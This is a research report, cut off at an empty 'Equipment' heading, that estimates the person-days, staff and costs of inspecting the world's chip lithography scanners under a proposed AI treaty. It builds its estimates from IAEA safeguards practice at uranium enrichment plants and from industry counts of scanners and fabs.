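# What it would take to inspect the world's chip lithography scanners: effort and cost estimated from IAEA practice at enrichment plants

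## Background: scanners, chip plants and nuclear safeguards

Lithography scanners project a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and every plant that makes advanced AI chips depends on them. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development and send inspectors to check that governments comply. Some proposals extend those checks to the chip plants, or fabs, and the scanners inside them. No such agreement is in force, and the body that would verify one, called a compute agency here, does not exist. The nearest working model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear plants do not supply weapons programmes. Its practice at uranium enrichment plants is a starting point for estimating how many days, people and dollars it would take to inspect scanners.

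### What a scanner does

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A scanner prints the pattern for each layer. ASML's *Lithography principles*, a primer from the Dutch company that leads the market, describes the scanner as essentially a projection system. It shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer's light-sensitive coating. The scanner then shifts the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Other machines etch or fill the printed pattern, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for the next layer.

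Scanners fall into three classes by how fine a detail they can print, and shorter wavelengths of light print finer detail. Legacy tools use i-line light or dry deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, i-line machines could print features of 280 nanometres (nm) when the first DUV systems arrived, and a modern DUV machine with a wavelength of 248 nm can print features of 80 nm. Immersion DUV tools use 193 nm light and expose the wafer through water, which lets them print features of 38 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools, which only ASML makes, use 13.5 nm light and print features of 13 nm. No DUV machine can match that resolution, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*.

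Inspecting EUV tools alone would miss some advanced chip production, because fabs can also make advanced chips using only immersion DUV tools. Even where fabs do use EUV, it prints only some of the layers. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* (2026) notes that the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC uses EUV for only a handful of critical layers in its 3 nm generation of chips, and immersion DUV for most of the others. (Labels such as "3 nm" name a generation of chips, not a physical width on them.) A fab without EUV can print a fine layer by exposing it several times with immersion tools. At the 7 nm generation, this takes up to 34 patterning steps, compared with nine with EUV. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC has made 7 nm processors for Huawei this way, as ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China.

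There are few alternatives to the scanner. Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which mechanically presses the pattern into the wafer's coating. It handles 80 to 100 wafers an hour, roughly half the rate of a current EUV tool, and contact between the template and the wafer causes defects that can ruin a chip. No major contract chipmaker has committed to mass-producing processors with it. For now, a fab without scanners has no practical way to make advanced chips, even if it has all the other equipment.

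### What inspectors do at an enrichment plant

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors use as fuel. A gas centrifuge enrichment plant raises that share. Operators heat uranium hexafluoride into a gas and feed it through long chains of spinning cylinders, called cascades, which gradually separate the lighter isotope from the heavier one. Enriched product leaves at one station and depleted "tails" at another. Most power reactors need uranium with only a few per cent uranium-235, while weapons need a far higher share, and the same kind of centrifuge can produce both.

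Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that declared nuclear material and plants are not used for weapons. *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), an IAEA guide for plant designers, lists three things for inspectors to detect: the removal of declared uranium, the production of extra low-enriched uranium from undeclared feed, and enrichment above the declared maximum.

Most of an inspector's work at an enrichment plant is checking records and measuring material. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports the government has filed. They count cylinders of uranium, weigh a random selection and take samples for laboratory analysis. Once a year they verify the whole physical inventory, usually while the plant keeps running. Between these annual checks they visit about once a month, on unannounced dates several times a year, or both. They aim to have every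 shipment and receipt available for checking and to verify at least 20% of the flow.

Seals and cameras let inspectors rely on what they established at earlier visits. If the seal on a cylinder is still intact, the inspector does not need to measure the contents again. Inspectors also walk through the cascade halls, sometimes without warning, and compare the pipework with the declared design, looking for new valves or for places where someone could add or withdraw gas. Since 1996 they have also taken environmental samples, which can reveal enrichment above the declared level. Centrifuge design is secret, so plants set fixed inspection routes that keep sensitive parts out of view. The IAEA accepts covers over equipment only where restricting access to the location would not protect the secret adequately.

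### Units of inspection effort

The legal unit of effort is the person-day of inspection (PDI), a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for at most eight hours in total. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) counts even a one-hour visit as a full PDI, and two inspectors who spend three days at a plant use six PDI. Safeguards agreements equate 300 PDI with one person-year of inspection. This accounting convention is a poor guide to staffing, because a year has only about 261 weekdays, before subtracting any leave.

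A field day is a calendar day that an inspector spends in the field, and the IAEA's count includes associated travel and rest. Someone who flies out on Monday, inspects a plant on Tuesday and Wednesday and flies home on Thursday has spent four field days and two PDI. Annual totals for the whole agency are usually in field days, and Nuclear Engineering International reported more than 14,000 for 2023. Agreements on single plants use PDI, so their figures can't be meaningfully added to the agency's totals, or divided by them, without a conversion.

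The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion, and it determines how often inspectors visit. It is based on an estimate of how quickly a cheat could make a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from NPEC, a Washington think tank on nuclear proliferation, quotes the IAEA's definition of "conversion time": the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb, excluding transport and final assembly. Material that takes less time to convert therefore requires more frequent visits. The IAEA can accept a longer detection time in a country where it has concluded that no undeclared material exists.

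Nobody has set a timeliness goal for scanners. By analogy with nuclear safeguards, it would depend on how long a government needs to make a dangerous number of chips with a diverted or misused scanner. That time differs a good deal depending on whether the scanner is removed or misused in place.

### Proposals to inspect fabs

The case for inspecting chip production is that it is concentrated in a few places, whereas AI chips are hard to find once they go missing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Their report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI, recommends monitoring the chip supply chain. They argue that because the chain is narrow, governments could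 also track critical components such as EUV machines, which would probably make it feasible to prevent covert chip production for years.

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical regime in which suppliers of cutting-edge chip-making machines and the fabs that use them would both file accounts of the machines. Inspectors at the fabs would look for undeclared machines, tampering and diversion, and would verify the plant's design, with continuous monitoring at the gates. Baker presents this as an illustration, not a policy suggestion. He warns that opening up the machines to confirm that they build required devices into each chip might be much harder and more disruptive than examining finished chips, and might put more secrets at risk.

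Scher and Thiergart would use human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits inside a fab to confirm that it has its declared capacity and makes nothing unauthorised. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives examples of rules these visits might enforce, such as a maximum number of chips or a list of permitted designs. It also includes the shutdown of whole fabs, which satellites and electricity monitoring could confirm from outside.

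The most developed legal text is a draft treaty, also from MIRI, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a technical body would monitor AI chip plants and "key inputs to chip production", with EUV machines as one of the suggested places to start. AI chip production would stop wherever it could not be monitored. Member states could transfer equipment for making AI chips to one another only with the consensus of an executive council led by the United States and China. Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its fabs, could join through a side arrangement like the one that already lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear facilities. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not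 exist.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools. The most relevant here is the physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material at a site. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential list of the hardware in a data centre, and she rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand one. The list could easily be adapted to a fab, where it would give the model, serial number and position of each scanner, but no international body has the power to demand that list either.

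This literature is weakest in its estimates of effort. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible in under a year, but they have low confidence in most of their ratings and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They say many of their mechanisms would take substantial work by thousands of people, but assume those people would be easy to find. That assumption needs testing against the record of an inspectorate that has had to recruit and pay its staff.

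### Why enrichment plants, and where the comparison strains

Enrichment plants resemble fabs in three ways that matter to an inspector. First, few companies can supply the critical machines. Only a handful of organisations build centrifuges on a commercial scale, while ASML holds about 83% of the lithography market, according to Tom's Hardware, and has a monopoly in EUV. Second, the plants are dual-use, since some of the processes that make AI chips also make smartphone chips. Third, the equipment is sensitive, so the operator has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away from parts of it.

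The comparison is imperfect because inspectors would check different things. At an enrichment plant, they mainly measure material. Uranium that enters must either leave or remain, so a shortfall shows up in the balance. The IAEA's legal limit on routine inspection also depends on the quantity of material. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to 5% or less, the limit is normally 100 PDI a year plus 0.4 PDI for each "effective kilogram", a measure of quantity that takes enrichment into account. A fab has no equivalent of the effective kilogram, and a forbidden wafer leaves no trace in the room for an inspector to swab. The evidence would be mainly in the machine's logs and the fab's production records, both of which the operator keeps.

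Scanners are also separate objects with serial numbers. The IAEA distinguishes bulk plants, such as enrichment plants, where material is loose and changes form, from item facilities, such as most power reactors, where it sits in discrete units that inspectors can count. Bulk plants generally need more intensive verification, and the legal ceiling for a reactor or a sealed store is only 50 PDI a year. Inspection days at enrichment plants therefore probably overstate the work of confirming that scanners are where they should be, but may well understate the work of confirming what the scanners print.

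The legal basis would also differ. Most countries' safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, and enrichment plants are inspected because they hold it. A treaty on scanners would be more like the IAEA's older item-specific agreements, which can cover named equipment and facilities and oblige inspectors to detect their misuse.

### Three inspection tasks

Inspecting a scanner involves three jobs that differ in how long they take, who can do them and how often they need repeating, so estimates of effort go wrong when they treat it as a single job.

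Inspectors would have to confirm that each scanner is present, which means finding the machine, reading its serial number and making sure that it is more than an empty shell. The nuclear counterpart is the physical inventory verification, in which, as the IAEA describes it, inspectors confirm the presence of the declared inventory. ASML's newest type of EUV machine weighs 150 tonnes and travels in 250 crates, and Intel says that assembling one on site takes six months and 250 engineers. A government that moved such a tool to a secret fab would lose months before it printed a wafer, so infrequent visits may be enough. Older and smaller tools would leave inspectors less time to detect a move.

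Checking that a scanner has not been altered would follow the model of design information verification, in which the IAEA compares a plant with its declared design. Most of the nearly 1,300 sites under safeguards get this check, like the inventory check, once a year. The check is awkward to apply to scanners because their owners legitimately alter them all the time. One current EUV model prints 195 wafers an hour, and an upgrade raises that to 230, so a fab can gain capacity without any change to its list of machines. Export controls already bar ASML from raising the throughput of the restricted tools it has installed in China by more than 1%. An inspector would need the service history and enough training to tell a repair from an upgrade.

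The hardest of the three questions is whether a scanner is used as declared. An immersion DUV scanner can print permitted chips in the morning and layers of a forbidden chip in the afternoon, without being modified or moved. Only the masks, the number of exposures per layer and the destination of the wafers differ. This misuse needs no conversion time beyond the weeks or months that wafers spend in the fab, so the timeliness goal for checking use would have to be much shorter than the one for checking presence. Checking use would also bring inspectors, or their instruments, closest to the information that chipmakers guard most carefully.

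## Industry counts of scanners and fabs

An inspectorate's workload depends on how many scanners exist and how many sites hold them. ASML's sales figures and the chip industry's lists of fabs give a rough estimate of 8,500 scanners across somewhat fewer than 1,000 sites at the end of 2026. About 375 of those scanners are EUV tools, located at around 20 sites.

### The size of the fleet

The best starting point is a direct count in *Revitalization through refurbishment*, an article on ASML's website, which puts the number of the company's machines in use in fabs at more than 5,000 at the end of 2022 (Powers, 2023). Adding later sales brings the count up to date, but ASML publishes several sales totals for the same year. For 2025, its *Strategic report* gives 535 systems, which apparently include measuring and inspection equipment. Its *Financial performance* gives 327 lithography systems,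 which ASML (2026) splits into 300 new machines and 27 used ones. Most used machines were already part of the fleet, so only the 300 new ones add to the count.

ASML (2026) reported 153 new systems in the first half of 2026, and Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) gives 113 more for the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 380.

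ASML estimates that about 95% of the systems it sold in the last 30 years are still in use. If the average machine from that period is about 12 years old, the 5% no longer in use amount to a loss of roughly 0.4% a year.

| Step | ASML machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In fabs at the end of 2022 | 5,000 | Reported as "more than 5,000" |
| New in 2023 | +380 | Assumed equal to 2024 |
| New in 2024 | +380 | Reported |
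| New in 2025 | +300 | Reported |
| New in 2026 | +380 | 266 reported to September, the rest assumed |
| Retired, 2023–2026 | −90 | Assumed 0.4% a year |
| **In fabs at the end of 2026** | **6,350** | |

The retirement rate comes from a company that advertises how long its machines last, so it may be too low. If 2% of machines retired each year, the fleet would be about 6,000. If the 2022 count was actually 5,400, sales in 2023 reached 420, and no machines retired, the fleet would be about 6,900.

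Machines made by Nikon, Canon and the Chinese makers are much harder to count than ASML's. If ASML's 83% share of the lithography market applied to the whole fleet, the other makers would have about 1,300 machines in use. That is probably too low, because market share usually measures the value of recent sales, and expensive EUV machines raise ASML's share. Nikon and Canon sell mainly cheaper tools and had larger shares in earlier decades. This report uses a working figure of 2,200 for the other makers, with a ceiling of 4,000. Both are guesses, and they are the least certain numbers in the estimate of the world fleet, which comes to about 8,550 scanners, with a range of 7,300 to 10,900.

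### EUV, immersion and legacy tools

EUV scanners are the easiest class to count because they are new and only ASML makes them. ASML had shipped its 100th EUV system by the end of 2020, according to Optics.org's *ASML smashes sales record after shipping 100th EUV system* (2021), and sold 31 that year. It sold 44 in 2024 and 48 in 2025. If it sold 40 a year from 2021 to 2023, the total reached 312 by the end of 2025. ASML expects to ship about 65 more in 2026, which would bring the total to about 375.

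The website Live in the Future estimated that roughly 280 were operating in mid-2026, about 60 fewer than this method gives for the same date. Early machines that no longer run and new ones still being assembled could explain part of the gap. A range of 310 to 410 for the end of 2026 allows for both the lower figure and stronger sales than those assumed for some years.

The immersion count needs more guesswork. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* lists 129 immersion systems sold in 2024, Tom's Hardware gives 131 for 2025, and ASML put its 2026 capacity at around 130. Earlier sales were slower. Counterpoint Research's *ASML Net Sales Q1 2022* records 18 in a single quarter, or about 70 a year. Assuming 100 sales in 2023 and an average of 65 a year from 2007 to 2022 gives about 1,500 ASML immersion tools. Adding an allowance of 200 for Nikon's machines raises the working figure to 1,700.

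The remaining machines are legacy tools, many of them old. Powers counted about 1,800 machines still in use from the PAS 5500 series, which ASML launched in 1991. They made up more than a third of ASML's fleet at the time of the count.

| Class | Working figure, end of 2026 | Range | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 375 | 310–410 | 4% |
| Immersion DUV | 1,700 | 1,300–2,100 | 20% |
| Legacy | 6,475 | 5,000–9,000 | 76% |
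| **All scanners** | **8,550** | **7,300–10,900** | **100%** |

The uncertainty is mostly in the legacy class. An agreement that covered only EUV and immersion tools, the two classes that matter most for AI chips, would apply to about 2,100 machines, and the number of old Nikon and Canon steppers in the field would matter little.

### From fab lists to sites

Inspectors travel to sites, and a large site may hold dozens of scanners. The most complete public counts of sites come from SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, but its totals include some an inspector would have no reason to visit yet.

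SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026) lists 1,612 "front-end" facilities and lines, which process wafers rather than package finished chips. Of these, 150 are future facilities that may begin volume production in 2026 or later. Without them the total is 1,462, or slightly more if some have already opened.

SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers 424 fabs and lines for 300 mm wafers, the largest size in use. These include research and pilot lines, and fabs at every stage from planning to closure. For the older 200 mm size, SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) covers more than 348 fabs and lines but counts only 227 high-volume production fabs in 2026. If the same ratio held for 300 mm wafers, there would be about 275 production fabs.

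That correction removes too much for inspection purposes, because it excludes research lines as well as planned ones. Research lines can hold the most advanced machines. In 2025, ASML sold four High-NA EUV systems, its newest type, and all of them went to customers' research facilities. A range of 275 to 350 equipped 300 mm lines is therefore more useful than the production count alone.

SEMI counts lines separately even where several share a campus. Assuming 1.5 to 2 lines per site, the 300 mm figure corresponds to about 140 to 230 sites, and the 1,462 lines of all wafer sizes correspond to about 730 to 975. The second range is probably an upper limit on sites with scanners, since some plants that process small wafers can use simpler equipment.

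### Who holds the tools, and where

TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron account for nearly all EUV use. The site numbers below are estimates based on these companies' known leading-edge locations, and could be off by a few either way, depending on when fabs open.

| Holder | Where | Estimated EUV sites |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan, United States | 4–5 |
| Samsung | South Korea, United States | 2–4 |
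| SK Hynix | South Korea | 1–2 |
| Intel | United States, Ireland | 3 |
| Micron | Taiwan, Japan, United States | 2–4 |
| Others, including the Japanese start-up Rapidus, the Belgian research centre imec and ASML itself | Japan, Belgium, Netherlands, United States | 3–5 |
| **Total** | | **15–23** |

If there are 20 EUV sites, each has about 19 EUV machines on average. Scher and Thiergart give a similar figure of fewer than 20 facilities for the most advanced AI chips, but their count is narrower, since EUV sites also include those where Micron and SK Hynix make memory.

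Many more companies own immersion tools than EUV tools. They include all five large EUV users, along with Kioxia in Japan, UMC in Taiwan, SMIC in China, GlobalFoundries in the United States and Germany, and STMicroelectronics in France. Many other 300 mm fabs make power chips or sensors that need no immersion tools. If about half of the 300 mm sites have immersion tools, there are between 70 and 115 such sites. A reasonable working figure is 100, which would mean an average of about 17 immersion tools per site.

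ASML's sales give some idea of how those 100 sites divide by country. In 2025, China accounted for 33% of sales, South Korea 25%, Taiwan 22% and the United States 12%, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. These are probably shares of value, so they need adjusting to estimate shares of sites. China bought no EUV machines, so its share of DUV sales was higher than 33%. South Korea's purchases go to a few very large memory plants, so its share of sites must be lower than 25%. A plausible division is 30 to 40 immersion sites in China, 15 to 20 in Taiwan, about 15 in the United States, about 10 in South Korea, and the remaining 20 or so in Japan, Singapore, Europe and Israel.

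Whether a regime covers only EUV scanners or immersion scanners as well affects its politics and its travel budget. Under an EUV-only regime, inspectors would travel mainly to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and rarely to China unless they were looking for undeclared machines. If immersion scanners were included, China would probably have the most sites.

Legacy tools are spread most thinly, with fewer than eight per site if 6,475 tools are divided among 850 sites, the middle of the range above. By April 2008, 82 chipmakers were already using ASML's KrF machines, the dry DUV type with a 248 nm wavelength. Extending inspections from EUV scanners to all scanners would multiply the number of machines by about 23 and the number of sites by more than 40.

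### Growth to 2031

ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027, from around 65 a year to about 85, and its immersion capacity from around 130 to about 170. In July 2026 it was considering another 30% increase for 2028. In October its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the 2027 and 2028 increases would not meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to raise capacity further (*Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

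The projection below assumes that ASML achieves both increases, sells all it can make, and then keeps output constant from 2028 to 2031. Demand may not stay steady, because SEMI expects spending on 300 mm equipment to fall by 6% in 2030 before it recovers. For legacy tools, the projection adds a net 140 machines a year, based on ASML's sales in 2024 and 2025, and adds none for Nikon and Canon.

| Class | End of 2026 | End of 2031 | Increase |
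|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 375 | 900 | 140% |
| Immersion DUV | 1,700 | 2,750 | 62% |
| Legacy | 6,475 | 7,200 | 11% |
| **All scanners** | **8,550** | **10,850** | **27%** |

An agency staffed for the 2026 EUV fleet would therefore have more than twice as many machines to check five years later. Even if ASML's EUV output stayed at 65 scanners a year, the fleet would nearly double. Retirements will offset little of this growth, since ASML intends to keep even the PAS 5500 in service until at least 2035.

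The inspection workload can rise more slowly than the number of scanners. A new scanner at a site that inspectors already visit adds a serial number to check, while a new site adds a trip, a design to verify and an access agreement to negotiate. SEMI's 300 mm list gained 14 fabs and lines and lost one in roughly the three months before its latest edition, though some of the additions may still be plans. Machine counts also understate the growth in what a fab can produce. ASML's next standard EUV model, due in 2027, will print 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, and fabs are also buying upgrades for machines they already own.

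### What the sales data leave out

Sales records show where a machine was first sent, which may not be where it is now. ASML sold 38 used systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025, so it has a record of those transfers. But chipmakers also sell surplus machines directly to other manufacturers, as ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* describes, and those sales may not appear in ASML's figures. The problem is worst for legacy tools, but new EUV machines move too. In early 2021, according to AllMind's *ASML Q1 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), ASML bought back two new systems from a customer whose plans had been delayed and arranged to ship them to another customer.

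Stored machines are a more serious gap in the count. If the 5,000 machines at work in 2022 were 95% of those sold, about 260 others were not in use. Their owners may have scrapped them, stripped them for parts or put them in a warehouse. The difference hardly matters for an estimate of the working fleet, but it matters to an inspectorate because a complete scanner in storage could be used for undeclared production. A treaty would need to require declarations of idle and dismantled machines as well as working ones.

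Sale dates also don't reliably show when machines arrived. ASML shipped nine EUV systems in the first quarter of 2022 but booked only three as sold, because it records some sales only after the customer has accepted the machine. The other six were on their way to customers, or already there, but missing from the sales count. The same difference probably explains why Fouquet described 65 EUV shipments in 2026 as a rise of more than 50%, when 65 is only about 35% more than the 48 sales ASML had booked the year before. These gaps close over time, so they barely affect a total built up over many years, but they would matter a great deal to an inspector matching a list of serial numbers to the machines on a fab's floor.

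## Records of inspection days and costs at enrichment plants

Inspecting a commercial enrichment plant probably takes between 70 and 125 person-days of inspection (PDI) a year, although the legal limit for a large plant can exceed 900. This estimate is based on an IAEA plan from 1985 and later descriptions of practice, because the IAEA reports its effort only as a worldwide total. Only about a tenth of the days in the 1985 plan are spent looking at the machinery, which is the part of the work most like inspecting a fab. Each day an inspector spends in the field costs about €12,200, averaged over the whole agency.

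### The legal ceiling

Most safeguards agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraphs 79 and 80 cap the routine inspection that a government must accept at each kind of plant. The cap depends on the larger of the plant's inventory and annual throughput, measured in effective kilograms (E).

| Kind of plant | Most routine inspection in a year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
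| Reactor or sealed store | 50 PDI |
| Other plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E PDI, or 450 PDI if that is more |
| Any other plant, including most commercial enrichment plants | 100 + 0.4 × E PDI |

The 100 PDI in the last row is a third of a person-year of inspection. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. For a plant that ships 1,000 tonnes of uranium a year at 4.5%, the sum is:

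- 1,000,000 kg × 0.045² = 2,025 effective kilograms
- 2,025 × 0.4 = 810 PDI
- 810 + 100 = 910 PDI a year

Because enrichment is squared, the ceiling is very sensitive to it. The same tonnage at 3% comes to 900 effective kilograms and a ceiling of 460 PDI. Depleted tails add little to the ceiling. If the tails contained 0.25% uranium-235, the plant in the example would produce about 8,200 tonnes of them, and shipping them all out in the same year would add only about 160 PDI.

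Above 5% enrichment, the square-root formula applies, and its minimum gives even a tiny plant a high ceiling. In December 2024, Iran's Fordow plant was speeding up production to at least 35 kg a month of uranium enriched to 60%, according to *Iran Accepts Tougher Oversight at Fordow Enrichment Plant, IAEA Reports* (Murphy, 2024). A year at that rate yields 420 kg, or 151 effective kilograms. The formula gives 369 PDI, so the minimum of 450 applies. Counting only that output, the ceiling for less than half a tonne of uranium is about half the ceiling for 1,000 tonnes of power-reactor fuel.

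Actual effort is usually far below the ceiling. Under paragraph 78, the IAEA must keep routine inspection to the minimum that is still effective. Paragraph 81 lists what the actual figure should depend on, including how accessible the material is, how good and independent the national accounting system is, and what other nuclear plants the country has. The IAEA and the government negotiate a number for each plant and write it into a "facility attachment", an annex to the agreement. According to IAEA (1985), a booklet on safeguards at nuclear plants, the ceilings for everything under safeguards in 1982 added up to about 43,000 PDI a year, and the negotiated figures added up to about a quarter of that.

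A scanner treaty could use the structure of this formula, with a fixed allowance for each fab plus an amount for each scanner, weighted by class. But these amounts would be ceilings, and a budget based on their sum would overstate the work by a factor of four if governments bargained as they had by 1982.

### A planned year at one plant

The IAEA booklet also describes a model year for a centrifuge plant with a capacity of up to 1,000 tonnes of separative work. Separative work measures the effort needed to separate isotopes, and one tonne of it yields about 0.23 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3%.

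| Part of the year | Visits | PDI | PDI per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory check | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Interim inspections | 10 | 54 | 5.4 |
| Unannounced visits to the cascade halls | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| **Total** | **23** | **116** | |

Inspectors check the whole inventory once a year, and their interim inspections deal mainly with the flow of material. They also make short, unannounced visits to look for changes to the plant itself.

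The booklet puts the legal ceiling for this plant at about 180 PDI. The formula gives 183 PDI for an output of 230 tonnes at 3%, which is 207 effective kilograms. The plan uses almost two thirds of the ceiling, a much higher share than the quarter used worldwide.

These figures describe planned inspections, not what inspectors did. In 1985 the IAEA had worked at only a few centrifuge plants and never inside the cascade halls, so it called its discussion preliminary. The plan lists 10 interim inspections in its table and 15 in its text, although both versions give a total of 116 PDI. The IAEA also warns that comparisons between plants may mislead, because even a brief visit counts as a full PDI.

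Other effort estimates from that period are also planning tools. The Pacific Northwest Laboratory, working for an American programme of technical assistance to the IAEA, used a computer model to estimate how different safeguards criteria would change the inspection effort. A compute agency would need a similar model to compare rules before adopting them, but such a model can't show how many days inspectors actually spent at a plant.

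### Unannounced visits to the cascade halls

The 12 unannounced visits were the hardest part of the plan to agree on, because governments wanted to keep their centrifuge designs secret. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes how disputes over access delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. The Hexapartite project, which began around 1980, produced one.

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran a joint enrichment programme and tried to negotiate as a bloc, but even they struggled to agree. By late 1981, Walker finds, the British and the West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with inspectors for the plant at Almelo. Negotiations were still going on in 1985, a former IAEA negotiator recalls in a training series from PNNL, an American government laboratory.

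The compromise was "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors may enter the cascade halls only a few times a year, but the operator doesn't know when. They check the pipework against the declared design, and may also measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes, take samples, or seal valves and flanges.

The IAEA based the frequency of visits on how long a cheat would need to rearrange the cascades and produce a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for a bomb. The booklet's estimates ranged from 4 to 12 visits a year, depending on the plant's design.

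Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a set of lecture slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives a rule of thumb that making one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 5,000 kg of separative work. A commercial plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year does that much in under two days, so nearly all the warning time comes from the work of changing the pipes, which is what inspectors look for on their visits. Boyer also modelled Iran's much smaller Natanz plant, with a capacity of about 9 tonnes a year, and found that it would need 117 days to make the same quantity, even starting from uranium already enriched to 3.5%.

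The same reasoning would work for scanners, but rearranging equipment would not be the larger part of the delay, as it is at enrichment plants. Misusing an immersion DUV scanner needs no rearranging, so nearly all the delay is production time, and a walk through the fab would not reveal the misuse.

The access rules have since needed revisiting. The IAEA's 2019 guide for plant designers refers to weaknesses in the Hexapartite approach and warns that some plants could make highly enriched uranium faster than people once assumed. Boyer points out another gap, which is that an operator could enrich undeclared uranium while leaving the cascades as the drawings show them.

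### Reported practice

By 2009 the cascade-hall visits were routine. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) puts them at 4 to 14 a year, with inspectors typically asking to enter within two hours of giving notice. The annual inventory check could take 10 inspectors five working days at a large plant, which matches the 50 PDI in the 1985 plan. For the rest of the year, inspectors made either monthly scheduled inspections or three to six short-notice random ones.

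Boyer gives a similar pattern for 2014, with an annual check, 11 monthly interim inspections, and 4 to 12 cascade-hall visits at plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Neither source gives total PDI. The totals in the table below are estimates that assume each visit takes as long as in the 1985 plan.

| Pattern of interim visits | Annual check | Interim visits | Cascade-hall visits | Estimated PDI a year |
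|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, on scheduled dates | 50 | 11 × 5.4 = 59 | 4–14 | 113–123 |
| Three to six a year, on random dates | 50 | 16–32 | 4–14 | 70–96 |

The lower row is less certain. An inspector who comes four times a year may have more to check on each visit than one who comes every month, so the saving may be smaller than it looks. The 1985 visit lengths may also be too short for the largest modern plants. The plant in the ceiling example, with 1,000 tonnes of product at 4.5%, would need about 6,900 tonnes of separative work a year, nearly seven times the capacity in the 1985 plan. Its inspection workload would probably be less than seven times as large, because inspectors check only a sample of the cylinders.

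These totals also leave out visits to verify a plant's design, which the IAEA counts separately from inspections. Durst and colleagues say these visits can be quarterly or even monthly while a plant is under construction. In one year, as pandemic restrictions were easing, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 design verifications and 140 "complementary accesses", according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. Complementary access lets inspectors look for undeclared activity in places that routine inspections don't cover. Design verifications made up 22% of all these visits.

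Agreed inspection effort also varies by country. According to the IAEA booklet, it can be lower in Japan and in the countries covered by Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, because special arrangements there let the IAEA cooperate with existing inspection systems. A compute agency could negotiate something similar where a national regulator already had competent inspectors. In Brazil, Europe and Japan, the agreed number of days is set in each plant's facility attachment, which governments do not normally publish.

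The IAEA applies safeguards only at selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. Its experience in those states is therefore a weak guide to a scanner treaty, which would need both the United States and China to open all their relevant fabs.

A change in what an enrichment plant makes can multiply the inspection visits, even if the plant adds no centrifuges. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, compared with a year for low-enriched uranium. Murphy reported that when Fordow raised its output of uranium enriched to 60% in December 2024, Iran agreed to more frequent and more intense safeguards at the plant.

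Those arrangements have since ended, which shows that an agency can have the staff and budget for inspections and still be unable to carry them out. Field verification in Iran stopped completely in February 2026 because of the military conflict, according to a statement by the IAEA's director general to its board (IAEA, 2026). When it resumed around the start of June, inspectors went only to the Bushehr power reactor. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the plants that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Iran had also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025.

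The figures so far differ in status as well as size:

| Figure | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Plant shipping 1,000 tonnes at 4.5% | 910 PDI | Legal ceiling |
| Plant in the 1985 plan | about 180 PDI | Legal ceiling |
| Plant in the 1985 plan | 116 PDI | Plan |
| Commercial plant, 2009–2014 | 70–125 PDI | Estimate from described practice |
| All plants under safeguards, 1982 | about 43,000 PDI | Legal ceiling |
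| All plants under safeguards, 1982 | about 11,000 PDI | Negotiated effort |
| All IAEA field work, 2023 | over 14,000 field days | Record |

Only the last row measures work that inspectors did, and it is in a different unit from the others.

### Equipment

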